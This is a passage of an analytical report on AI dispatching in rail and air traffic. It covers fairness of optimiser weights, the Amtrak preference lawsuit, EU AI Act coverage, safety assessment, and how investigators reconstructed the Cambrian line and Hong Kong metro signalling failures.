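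Even a strong result doesn't prove discrimination. The software might break ties by timetable order, and the freight company's trains might usually come second in the timetable. But the railway would have to explain a measured imbalance, which is much harder than defending a single ten-minute wait.

The near-tie test can't detect unfair weights. Suppose the express would always wait 8 minutes if it went second, while the freight train's wait would vary evenly between 0 and 16 minutes. With equal weights, the freight train goes second whenever its wait would be less than 8 minutes, which is half the time. With a weight of 1.5 on the express's wait, the limit rises to 12 minutes and the freight train goes second on 75 percent of mornings, even if the software doesn't know who owns either train. The near-ties, now around 12 minutes, still split evenly.

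Reynolds, Ehrgott and Wang (2023), in *An evaluation of the fairness of railway timetable rescheduling*, studied this problem at Doncaster station in England, where seven competing passenger operators ran trains in January 2017. Their optimiser gave ordinary passenger trains 0.4 times the weight of expresses. They identified this weighting as a key cause of unfairness between operators.

The weight may still be justified. Expresses usually carry more passengers and travel further, so their delays can spread more widely, as Reynolds and colleagues point out. The new EU regulation also allows some types of traffic to have priority over others. The freight company's best argument is therefore probably that the railway has no evidence for choosing 1.5 over a weight below 1.25, which would let F go first.

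If the regulator agrees, it could order a different weight or a limit on inequality. Luan, Corman and Meng (2017), in *Non-discriminatory train dispatching in a rail transport market*, put fairness into the dispatching model as part of the objective or as a constraint. They measured unfairness by how far any one operator's delay cost was from the average. Such limits usually increase the overall weighted delay. For example, if a regulator ordered the railway to send F first on alternate mornings, the average weighted delay at the junction would rise from 10 to 11.

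Compensation for delays does not change how trains are dispatched. In Britain, the infrastructure manager, Network Rail, records the cause of every delay and settles payments with operators every four weeks. The payments partly protect an operator from delays that others cause, but reputational damage is hard to price, and the money does little for passengers who arrived late.

### A rule that a single decision can break

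American law gives Amtrak, the national passenger railway, preference over freight trains at any line, junction or crossing except in an emergency, as the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2024) sets out. The department accused Norfolk Southern, a freight railway that dispatches most of Amtrak's Crescent route between New York and New Orleans, of regularly breaking this rule.

In one of the department's examples, an Amtrak train waited more than an hour while three freight trains passed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norfolk Southern Accused of Delaying Amtrak Passenger Trains* (2024). Under a rule this strict, that wait is strong evidence of a violation on its own unless there was an emergency. Only 24 percent of southbound Crescent trains arrived on time in fiscal 2023, according to a government figure reported by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025), but this is less specific evidence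 because breakdowns and bad weather also delay trains.

An optimiser with a weight of 1.5 would not comply with this rule. With the speed restriction in its data, it would send F first because that order has the lower score, 12 against 15. If E were an Amtrak train, that order would be illegal. The developers would have to make the preference a constraint, which would sometimes increase total delay but would make violations easy to identify.

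The case ended in a settlement with no finding of liability. The terms, described in the Justice Department's *Norfolk Southern Agrees to Give Amtrak Trains Highest Priority Over Freight Trains* (2025), require the railway to hand over its records of Amtrak delays on the route. A supervisor must approve any non-emergency decision to deny an Amtrak train priority, and a vice president must certify compliance every year. Delay minutes on the Crescent fell 53 percent from 2024 to 2025, but the figure doesn't show how much the lawsuit contributed.

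Requiring a supervisor's approval would be a useful safeguard for AI dispatching too, because it makes a person responsible for each exception. But Amtrak can't bring a case itself, even when it has clear grounds. Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce Amtrak's preference, and the Norfolk Southern case was only the second such suit since Amtrak gained that preference in 1973, according to Stephens (2025), in *Justice Department, Norfolk Southern settle lawsuit over Amtrak's Crescent*. A bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Rail Passenger Fairness Act* (2025), would let Amtrak sue for itself.

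### Whom Article 86 covers

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-based decisions, but this right hardly applies to dispatching. The current text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers a person affected by a decision that an organisation makes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

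The article makes an exception for point 2 of Annex III, which concerns critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Steptoe, this point covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and air traffic are not on the list, but the right does not apply to them either, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III and no other point there includes train or air traffic dispatching. The Act leaves those mainly to the safety laws of each sector. Neither a driver held at an AI-controlled traffic light nor a passenger on a delayed train therefore has the right.

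Dispatchers may have a better claim to an explanation as employees, because Annex III does list systems that monitor and evaluate workers. If a railway used software to score dispatchers and disciplined one for a low score, that dispatcher could probably demand an explanation. If a manager instead read the decision records and drew their own conclusion, there would be no AI evaluation to explain.

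Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Researchers at AlgoSoc think this refers mainly to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has its own rules on automated decisions about individuals.

BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't specify who could reverse the decision or by when. The rail directive's appeal procedure doesn't mention AI, but it gives a freight company much more than Article 86 does.

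### The airline dispatcher's signature

An American airline dispatcher has legal authority to stop a flight. Under the FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), the captain and the dispatcher of a domestic flight are jointly responsible for planning it, delaying it and releasing it for departure. The dispatcher must monitor the flight, pass on safety information, and cancel or replan the flight if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it can't operate safely as planned. The airline remains responsible for operational control overall.

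eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* adds that both must sign the release, and may do so only if both believe the flight can be made safely. This applies equally to a route that came from Flyways, so the dispatcher can't sign merely because the software is usually right.

Legal authority to override a decision is less useful if using it harms a career. After Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed in 2000, investigators recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. Planning software could create similar pressure without an explicit request, for example by showing managers how much fuel each rejected suggestion would have saved.

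### Authority and blame

A signature also makes it easy to find someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, even when that person had little control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

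Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a control room light led operators to believe a valve had closed when it was stuck open. On Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. Public accounts of both accidents focused on human error, although the systems' design had made those errors more likely.

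The junction's decision record has the same weakness. It shows that a dispatcher accepted "E first" at 09:56:50, but not who forgot to enter the speed restriction or who designed a screen that left out the 6-minute running time. A manager looking for someone to blame will find the dispatcher's acceptance first, although experiments suggest that people who trust a system tend to follow its mistakes.

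In reply to Elish, people can contest a decision only if somebody has clear authority over it. If the railway protected its dispatchers by letting the software decide alone, nobody could blame them, but the engineer who knew about the speed restriction would have nobody to call. The freight company would also find it harder to get an answer, because each department could say that the algorithm had chosen the order.

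This is a good argument for letting dispatchers reject a recommendation, but not for blaming them for every one they accept. A dispatcher who took the engineers' call, saw the 6-minute figure and had two minutes to spare should have to explain why E went first. One who saw only "E first" and never heard about the restriction had no reason to object. In that case, the railway should look at how restrictions reach the software and who approved the screen. Norfolk Southern's settlement is a model for this because it makes both a vice president and the staff who dispatch the trains answer for compliance.

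## What regulators can demand and inspect

Norfolk Southern hands over its delay records because a settlement requires it to. A safety regulator can usually see such records without a lawsuit, but what it learns depends on when it asks and how much access it gets.

### Approval, supervision and evidence

Before a dispatching system enters service, a regulator may be able to refuse it or set conditions. At the junction, the regulator could usefully require the railway to compare the software's list of speed restrictions with the engineers' own list every hour. Once the system is running, inspectors can check whether anyone makes this comparison. If somebody alleges that the railway ignored a mismatch, the regulator needs the legal power to obtain the lists, logs and emails from that morning.

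A regulator can have strong powers to obtain evidence about a dispatching system but little power to approve it. In the EU, a national safety authority authorises a rail infrastructure manager's safety management system, the procedures the manager uses to control risk. The authority doesn't normally approve each program that dispatchers use. The manager must report major changes, but a new dispatching system may enter service under an authorisation that is several years old.

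Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), works in much the same way under safety regulations from 2006. Its inspectors get their powers to gather evidence from the much broader Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. They may enter premises, copy documents, take equipment away and require anyone with relevant information to answer questions. Prosecutors can't use those answers against the person who gave them, so a software engineer can admit a mistake at less risk. Neither law singles out AI, and both apply to a learned dispatcher as they would to a paper timetable. Inspectors can also prohibit an activity that risks serious injury, but not a system that only delays trains.

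*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives a more detailed list of powers for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act. The office can order a company to preserve its data, give access to an AI system and explain how it works. Its officials may also question staff and seal premises. But the regulation excludes AI in products that have their own safety laws, as well as safety components in critical infrastructure, so these powers will probably never apply to a dispatching system.

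### Four levels of access

A regulator with broad legal powers still has to decide what to ask for. The table shows what a regulator could establish at the junction with different kinds of access.

| Access | What the regulator can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether the supplier considered missing speed restrictions, and which tests it reports | Whether the installed software matches the documents |
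| Queries to the system | Whether the order changes when E needs more than 8 minutes | How it behaves in situations that nobody tried |
| Model and training data | Which version is running, and which disruptions it learned from | Why the developers chose the weights or left out a test |
| The supplier's engineers | Which faults they know about and what they decided not to fix | Whether their account is true, unless other evidence supports it |

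Documents take the least work to examine, and a gap in one can be enough reason to reject it. If the supplier's list of hazards doesn't mention outdated speed restrictions, the regulator can send the list back without running the software.

A regulator that can query the system could take 500 recorded situations in which a speed restriction applied, delete the restriction from each, and count how often the recommendation changes. It should choose close decisions, where a few minutes' delay could change the recommendation. If the recommendation never changes, the system probably ignores restrictions. But a supplier that runs the queries on its own computers learns what the regulator is testing, and could use a different version of the software to answer. To prevent this, the regulator should run a copy itself and compare the copy's hash with that of the software in the control room.

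Access to the model is most useful when people can read part of it. A regulator can read an optimiser's objective and constraints, which may be the most informative part of the file. With a neural network, it will usually learn more from the training data than from the model itself. If only 3 of 100,000 training examples include a speed restriction, the regulator has good reason to expect the network to handle speed restrictions poorly, even before testing it.

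An engineer can tell a regulator in one minute that the link carrying speed restrictions failed twice during trials. The regulator might otherwise spend weeks finding this in the logs, or never find it if the supplier deleted those logs. Interviews therefore work best early, when the regulator can still check what it hears.

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, authorities get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training and test data, remotely if necessary. They get the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. This restriction protects trade secrets and is sensible for most software. In dispatching, however, the railway may keep the weights in a settings file of a few lines, and a regulator should ask for that file at the start.

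### How an assessor tests a safety case

Under EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling safety, a safety case should include a definition of the system, evidence of how the supplier managed quality and safety, and the technical argument. Nobody checks every page of a large safety case. For a dispatching system, the central argument will probably rest on the safety layer, so an assessor has to test the premises behind it, such as the assumption that the data are correct.

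A safety case also lists conditions that others must meet. For example, a supplier might write that its system is safe provided the railway enters every speed restriction within 15 minutes. The supplier's argument is then complete on paper, but it depends on the railway, which may have no one assigned to enter restrictions overnight. An assessor who reads only the supplier's part of the safety case will miss this gap.

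Assessors often take a vertical slice, following one hazard from the top of the safety argument down to daily work. Suppose the hazard list for a junction includes "software uses an outdated speed limit", and the supplier's remedy is a warning whenever the list of speed restrictions is more than 10 minutes old. The assessor finds that requirement in the design, reads the test result, and then repeats the test by disconnecting the data link and watching the screen. The assessor also asks a dispatcher what they do when the warning appears, and checks the decision records for the last time it appeared.

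Everything might work up to this point, but the assessor might visit the engineers who impose speed restrictions and find that they sometimes forget to report one. The list would then be wrong even if it was updated a minute ago, so the warning would not appear. The supplier has built and tested a remedy for a broken data link, but an engineer forgetting to report a restriction is the more likely failure.

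Random sampling is better at finding widespread carelessness. If a safety case has 400 requirements and the evidence for 20 of them is faulty, an assessor who checks 30 at random has about a 20 percent chance of finding none of the 20. Checking 55 reduces this to just under 5 percent. But if only one requirement has faulty evidence, 55 checks will miss it 86 percent of the time. Assessors should therefore combine a random sample with slices through the worst hazards. They should choose both themselves, because a supplier that knows the sample in advance will tidy up those files.

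### When a railway has to call an assessor

European railways must follow a common safety method for risk assessment, Regulation 402/2013, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. A railway that plans a change affecting safety must first decide whether the change is significant. It considers the worst credible consequence of failure, how new and complex the change is, and how easily it can monitor or reverse the change. If the change is significant, an independent body must assess how the railway analysed and controlled the risks. If not, the railway only has to record why it decided the change was not significant.

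This gives the railway wide discretion over AI dispatching. The software is new and complex, which is a reason to carry out an assessment. But the railway could argue that none is needed, because the interlocking limits the consequences of a failure and dispatchers can go back to working without the software.

The method also requires a railway to consider recent changes together, even if none was significant on its own. This may be the most important criterion for dispatching. Each of DB InfraGO's planned changes to ADA-PMB, such as replacing telephone calls with digital messages, is modest, but a series of such changes could turn a system that advises people into one they rarely check.

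A railway under assessment can show that a risk is acceptable by following accepted codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly. For technical failures that could directly cause an accident with many deaths, the strictest target is at most one failure per billion operating hours, which testing alone can't demonstrate. The railway will therefore try to show that a dispatching error can't directly cause such an accident, which again depends on the safety layer.

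The software standard EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, demands more rigorous development the more safety depends on the software. Dispatching software normally falls into the lowest class because the interlocking performs the safety function. EN 50128 advised against using AI to correct faults in software in any higher class. Both standards also expect developers to trace each requirement to the part of the program that fulfils it. Developers can do this for a written constraint, such as a six-minute gap between trains, but not for a learned behaviour spread across a neural network. The standards are voluntary unless a contract or technical specification makes them compulsory.

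### Whether the AI Act reaches a dispatching system

The AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, and a dispatching system is probably not one. To check this, a regulator has to ask whether the system is AI, whether it is a "safety component", and which annex it falls under.

The Act covers systems that infer how to produce outputs such as recommendations. This clearly includes KI Dispo, which uses reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether the Act covers ADA-PMB. The amended Act lists "search and optimisation" among the types of AI for which assessors are approved. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude software that merely speeds up established optimisation methods, which is roughly what ADA-PMB's learned hints do. DB could therefore argue that ADA-PMB isn't AI under the Act.

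The European Parliament and Council also rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency or performance don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A system that aims only to reduce delay therefore qualifies only if its failure would be dangerous in this way.

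Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system designed to make a household gas appliance more efficient is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. The draft defines endangerment as an increase in hazard and requires more than a theoretical possibility. The interlocking is a good reason to say that a wrong order at the junction endangers nobody, but it is a weaker reason where a wrong plan could trap a train in a tunnel or overload an air traffic controller. On a literal reading of the draft's definition, a plan that makes trains approach many more red signals also increases a hazard.

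A railway system must also meet another condition. The Act counts it as high-risk only if it is part of a product that needs an independent conformity assessment. EU rail law requires this assessment for trains and signalling equipment, but treats traffic management as a matter of operating rules. AI inside a train protection system would therefore be high-risk, but a separate dispatching program probably would not. The draft's railway example is an on-board system that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions.

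### Traffic lights and the line around road traffic

AI used in road traffic can be classed as high-risk under a different provision, the list of critical infrastructure in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a summary for the public, gives "transport" as an example, but the legal text is narrower. According to the draft guidelines, AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but a platform that only analyses traffic flow is not, because it doesn't directly trigger changes that could affect safety.

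By this logic, SMART and ADA-PMB look more like the analysis platform, since both make recommendations to people. But the European Commission says that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III. These positions are hard to reconcile in a control room. If a dispatcher has 12 seconds for each recommendation, the software may trigger changes almost as surely as if it controlled the signals.

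The draft counts one road traffic control system as high-risk partly because its failure could cause gridlock and delay ambulances. A freight train waiting across a level crossing can do the same, but the rule wouldn't cover the system that put it there, because that system manages trains. Nor does the rule cover a road traffic system if its operator isn't among the organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical. *Critical Infrastructure*, the European Commission's online list of examples, also leaves out a tool that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid because its link to harm is indirect, even though bad forecasts could affect the grid's stability. A regulator could easily apply the same reasoning to air traffic forecasts.

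Suppliers have considerable influence over the result because they define what a system is for. But the Commission would look at the whole presentation, including advertising, and wouldn't accept a disclaimer that the rest of the material contradicts. The FAA leaflet on SMART states that controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated, then adds, "SMART helps them do that." The Act doesn't govern SMART's use in American airspace, but if a European supplier wrote the same sentence, a regulator could cite it as evidence that the system was meant to reduce a safety risk.

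All these examples come from a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also predates the July amendment and quotes the older definition of a safety component. Even so, Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that the final version will become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act.

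### What the duties would add, and when

If the Act's full duties did apply to the junction, they would work as follows.

| Article | Who must comply | What it requires | Effect at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Supplier | Automatic logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | There would be a log, but not necessarily one with the weight of 1.5 |
| 13 | Supplier | Enough transparency for the user to interpret the output, with instructions on accuracy and known risks | The instructions should warn about missing speed restrictions |
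| 14 | Supplier | A design that lets people understand its limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop it | Showing only "E first" would be hard to defend |
| 19 | Supplier | Logs under its control kept for at least six months | The log of that morning would survive an ordinary investigation's first weeks |
| 26 | Railway | Trained overseers with real authority, relevant input data, monitoring, and logs kept for at least six months | The railway couldn't leave all questions about data to the supplier |

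Article 26 comes closest to covering the actual fault, because it makes the user responsible for input data under its control. But it only requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and it's doubtful whether one missing speed restriction would break that rule. These articles also don't address whether 1.5 is a fair weight.

The duties for systems listed in Annex III, such as traffic lights, start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products under Annex I start on August 2, 2028. Lawmakers postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

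Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of a product model, so if a supplier installs one traffic-light controller in 2027, it can sell identical ones in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include most city traffic lights, must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether retraining a system every month counts as a significant design change. Regulators should settle this early, because otherwise a supplier could gradually replace a system's behaviour and still claim the exemption.

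Railways and aviation are in Section B of Annex I, so most of the Act doesn't apply to them directly, even when a system is high-risk. The Commission must, however, take Articles 8 to 15 into account when it writes new safety rules for each sector. The requirements in Articles 12 to 14 can therefore apply to trains and aircraft through those rules. The Commission doesn't have to consider Articles 19 and 26, which contain the six-month minimum for keeping logs and the duties of users.

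The July amendment moved machinery into Section B too, but for machinery it also requires the Commission to carry over Article 19 and the rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. There is no obvious reason why the maker of an industrial robot should have to keep logs under these rules when the maker of an AI train protection system might not. Rail and aviation regulators could correct this in their own rules.

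The amendment also gives national authorities a new way to gather evidence before approval. Under Article 60a, a member state may allow tests of high-risk Section B products in real conditions, following a plan agreed in advance by the supplier and the responsible authority. A railway authority could use such a plan to insist on planted errors, or trials during disruptions as well as quiet weeks. But member states don't have to offer these tests, and an ordinary dispatching program may not qualify for them.

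### Air traffic rules in Europe and the United States

European regulators have more power over system changes in aviation than in rail. An air traffic service provider must notify its authority of planned changes to its operational systems, and the authority decides which ones to review. If the authority decides to review a change, the provider needs its approval before putting the change into service. In rail, the company that wants to make a change first judges whether the change needs an outside assessment.

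These rules don't yet contain specific requirements for AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed some in NPA 2025-07, which responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as technology-neutral and says they cover subjects including transparency, human oversight and safety throughout a system's life. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework in the rules for each part of aviation.

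That second step matters most for dispatching. EASA intends to amend regulations on air traffic management, controllers' licences and ground equipment, among others, so the framework could cover flow management software as well as cockpits. The July amendment also requires the Commission to consider the AI Act in more aviation rules, including those on airline operations, the category that software like Flyways falls under. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

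EASA's guidance is more detailed. An earlier edition of its Concept Paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them as a team, which describes most of today's dispatching systems. The agency took comments on a third edition until August 12, 2026 (EASA, 2026). Companies can use these papers to prepare, but regulators can't yet enforce them as law.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* proposes introducing AI gradually, starting with less risky uses, and relying on existing aviation safety methods where possible. It also distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. This distinction is useful to auditors because a system that keeps learning may have changed since the regulator tested it. The roadmap does not set a pass mark for systems such as SMART.

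The FAA's internal orders require it to analyse safety risks before it changes the air traffic system. A separate office within the agency, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, supervises the part that runs air traffic. This is better than no separation, but the head of the agency is ultimately responsible for both.

| Rules | Binding | Not binding |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The amended Act, with duties for high-risk systems from 2027 and 2028 | Guidelines on the definition of AI; draft guidelines on high-risk systems |
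| European aviation | Notification and possible review of changes to air traffic systems | EASA's existing Concept Paper; its draft third edition; the proposals in NPA 2025-07 |
| United States aviation | Airline operating rules; internal FAA orders on safety risk | The FAA's AI roadmap |
| European rail | Safety authorisations; the common method for risk assessment | EN 50129 and EN 50716, unless a contract or specification requires them |
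| British rail | The 2006 safety regulations; Britain's version of the common method; inspectors' powers under the 1974 Act | The ORR's guidance on applying them |

Very little about SMART's assurance is public. The FAA's leaflet contains no hazard analysis, test results or limits on use, though the agency may have all of these. Without revealing how the supplier's model works, the FAA could publish at least a summary of the hazards it considered, the conditions under which staff should stop using SMART, and the size of software change that would trigger a new assessment. The Government Accountability Office has a legal right to the FAA's records, so if it takes up the request from House Democrats, it may be the first outsider to learn whether this evidence exists.

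## Reconstructing a decision after an accident

The Government Accountability Office would look at how the FAA manages SMART as a whole. An accident investigator has to explain one particular morning.

Suppose the junction decision ends in a collision. F's driver has heard that the wait will be 10 minutes, assumes at 10:11 that the signal has cleared, and passes it at red. E is still moving slowly through the section because of the speed restriction, and F runs into the back of it. The interlocking worked correctly, but the signal has no equipment to brake a train that passes it at red.

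Investigators could make four separate findings about the dispatching software.

| Finding | Main evidence | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Decision record, interlocking log, recorded calls | It recommended E first at 09:56 |
| What the same software would do again | Replay on the recorded inputs | It recommends E first again |
| Why it did so | Further runs with changed inputs | It used a running time of 6 minutes for E; above 8, it would have put F first |
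| Whether another decision would have prevented the harm | Simulation, plus assumptions about people | F would not have waited at that signal, but E would have waited at its own |

An investigator can be certain of one of these and know almost nothing about another. Sometimes one is enough, as when officials ruled out SMART as the cause of the halt in departures in November 2026. But after the 2017 failure on the Cambrian line in Wales, investigators struggled to establish even what the system had done. Speed restrictions were missing from the data, which had the same effect as at the junction, although the failure involved conventional software rather than AI.

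### How the Cambrian line lost its speed restrictions

The Cambrian line has no lineside signals. A computer called the radio block centre, in the control centre at Machynlleth, sends each train its permission to proceed and its speed limit. The driver sees the limit on a screen, and equipment on the train enforces it. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions in a second system, GEST, which passes them to the radio block centre. In October 2017 there were seven temporary restrictions, all meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

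The official account is *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). Just after 23:00 on October 19, the radio block centre restarted itself. It did this 10 to 12 times a year, as a precaution, in situations its programmers had not foreseen. This time, a train had requested a stretch of line that it had already given up to another train.

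A restart erased the temporary restrictions from the radio block centre's memory, so GEST had to send them again, but it sent none. The signallers compared GEST's screen with a printed list, as their instructions required, and saw a green flag at every restriction. The button for resuming service was also active, and they resumed service.

Three trains ran over the affected line the next morning, and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02 a fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, but nobody was hurt. Its driver reported a fault with the display.

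The green flags dated from before the restart. One part of the GEST program, the Operation thread, both sent restrictions to the radio block centre and updated the signallers' screen with what the centre held. When this thread stopped, the upload failed and the screen kept its old contents. Nothing monitored the Operation thread, and two other threads kept exchanging messages with the screen and the radio block centre every half second, so both connections appeared healthy.

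### Why the cause is only probable

A technician tried several restarts and then, shortly before noon, called the supplier, Ansaldo STS, now part of Hitachi. Its engineer advised deleting the contents of GEST's database and entering the restrictions by hand. Normal service resumed at 15:50, but by then the database contents were gone and new entries had overwritten the GEST server's event log. Staff saved a separate maintenance log. Neither the supplier nor Network Rail, which owns the line, had told them what else to keep, and they discarded the rest because it had never been useful before.

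The remaining evidence was contradictory. Brown, the RAIB inspector, said in his 2021 talk that GEST had recorded a request for the restrictions, but the maintenance log and the train's recorder contained no sign of one. Signallers saw the restrictions on their screen, but drivers did not see them in the cab. Brown's slides also cite the GEST log that wrongly showed the restrictions as loaded. This may be a different record from the server's event log, which, according to RAIB's report, nobody saved. The contradictions were useful because they suggested that the restrictions had disappeared somewhere between GEST and the radio block centre.

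Hitachi had to reverse-engineer its own product, GEST, to find out how the failure happened, because investigators could find little of the original design work. Engineers in Spain had developed GEST from software for an earlier high-speed line. Hitachi built a replica of the control centre's system in a laboratory in France, where its engineers stopped the Operation thread. The replica then behaved as the real system had, uploading nothing, showing green flags and raising no alarm.

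They still needed to find what could stop the thread in ordinary use. GEST stored each restriction in two formats, one based on kilometres and the other on distances from beacons in the track, and gave both the same identity. If one identity became corrupted and the two no longer matched, the thread stopped with the message "unknown exception". A technician had seen that message on October 20, after restarting a server with a copy of the suspect database. Clearing the database had allowed the other server to restart.

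RAIB could tell that any corruption must have occurred in the 22 days after a restart on September 27, because all the restrictions had loaded correctly then. But without the database, investigators couldn't prove that there had been any corruption, or tell whether a person, a software error or failing hardware had caused it. They also couldn't rule out electromagnetic interference, a power supply problem or a timing fault. RAIB therefore called the corrupted database a "probable" cause, its term for a factor that is highly likely but not certain.

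Brown's talk sets out how an investigator should test an explanation like this. The conditions the proposed failure requires must agree with the logged data. The failure must look to users as they described it at the time and leave the same traces in the logs. If engineers produced the failure artificially, they must also show that it could occur naturally. Even then, Brown warns, another failure might fit equally well. The Cambrian explanation does well on every point except the last, which the deleted data might have settled.

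RAIB was more confident about the design than about the trigger. One thread definitely served both the upload and the screen, so the lessons about the design hold even if something other than a corrupted database stopped the thread. Investigators of an AI system could also separate their findings by how certain they are. They might never learn why nobody entered the speed restriction at the junction, but could still establish that the dispatcher's screen left out the 6-minute running time.

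### How the flaw passed approval

European standards required the radio block centre to meet the highest of four safety levels, which allows about one dangerous failure per billion hours. Ansaldo had designed GEST only for the second-lowest level and relied on signallers checking the screen to make up the difference. That check could work only if the screen got its information independently of the upload, but no written requirement specified this. Engineers in France prepared the software requirements for programmers in Spain, who probably didn't know about this condition. The hazard analysis did require the screen to match the radio block centre at all times, but the test that should have confirmed this didn't cover the kind of software failure that occurred.

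The safety case relied on an unfinished French high-speed line that was to use the same product. The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, had not seen a full assessment of the French version and recorded this as a comment of the most serious kind. Ansaldo replied that the French client had not required a safety case for GEST and supplied the client's review of the wider system. The assessor accepted this and closed the comment.

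The French project later moved its temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart, which happened to remove the weakness. Neither the assessor nor Network Rail knew about the change. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales, but thought the signallers' check made it unnecessary.

Brown points out that independent assessors sample the evidence without examining the design and programming in depth, and that commercial interests can bias a safety case towards justifying the product. In this case, though, a larger sample would not have helped, because the assessor found the right gap and then accepted a weak answer.

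The Cambrian system has kept restrictions in permanent memory since May 2022, according to a letter from Stewart (2024) of the ORR. The letter adds that testing played only a small part in the argument for the new software, because no amount of conventional testing can guarantee how software will behave.

### A collision that investigators could repeat

Investigators in Hong Kong had much better evidence after two metro trains collided on March 18, 2019. At 02:44, outside passenger hours, the operator, MTR, was using 34 trains to rehearse a computer failure on a new signalling system. A train travelling at 19 km/h hit another travelling at 31 km/h on a crossover at Central station. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

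This software was conventional too. According to the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), the rehearsal simulated the failure of the main control computer and its backup, which left a third computer in charge. The third computer was designed not to copy all of the others' data, so that it would not also copy whatever had made them fail. It was supposed to rebuild its own list of places where trains' paths conflict, but because of a programming error from July 2017, the routine for this never ran. The crossover was therefore missing from the list, and the system let both trains enter it.

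EMSD's investigators ran the same software version on simulators at three sites, with the trains in the same positions, and reproduced the collision. They repeated the test with the actual control computers and on-board equipment from the incident, and the software behaved the same way. They found the cause by examining the program code.

### What a learned model would add

The Cambrian and Hong Kong investigations concerned conventional software, so they are only indirect evidence of how an investigation of AI traffic advice would go. They do show that conventional software can be opaque too. In RAIB's statement on the Cambrian report, Chief Inspector Simon French described digital systems as collections of "black boxes" whose workings can be hard to know, particularly when bought off the shelf.

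A learned dispatcher would make parts of the investigation harder. In Hong Kong, engineers could identify a routine that should have run. A neural network may run every routine correctly and still wrongly hold freight trains, because the fault lies in a large set of learned numbers. Investigators could look for the cause in the training data, such as too few examples of speed restrictions. To confirm it, they would have to add more examples, retrain the model and see whether it behaved differently.

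Brown's test of matching traces would also be less useful. The Cambrian software produced an error message when its thread stopped, but a neural network that makes a bad recommendation hasn't stopped or malfunctioned, and its log looks the same as it would for a good recommendation.

Retraining can't reliably recover a lost model either. In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) explain that an identical copy is hard to obtain because training starts from random numbers, takes the examples in random order and may run on hardware that doesn't repeat its results exactly. A supplier that has kept the training data and program, but not the finished model, may therefore be able to offer investigators only a similar one. Schneider and Breitinger consider records of a lost model's actual decisions more valuable than its training data, which show only what it should have learned.

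A saved learned model is easier to investigate in one respect, because investigators can copy it to another computer and try thousands of altered situations without the months of work that a replica like Hitachi's may require.

### What a replay needs

Replay means running the same software version on the recorded inputs to see whether it makes the same decision. Besides the decision record, investigators need the supporting software, the type of processor, and anything the system carried over from earlier runs. ADA-PMB, for example, takes many of its hints from the previous plan, so a replay without those hints might produce a different result.

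A solver's time limit can make a replay produce a different plan from the one the dispatcher saw. ADA-PMB's solver stops after 60 seconds, and a faster laboratory computer would get further in that time. If it found a better plan, investigators could wrongly conclude that the original system had malfunctioned. The record should show how much of the search the solver completed, so that the replay can stop at the same point.

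### How rounding can decide who goes first

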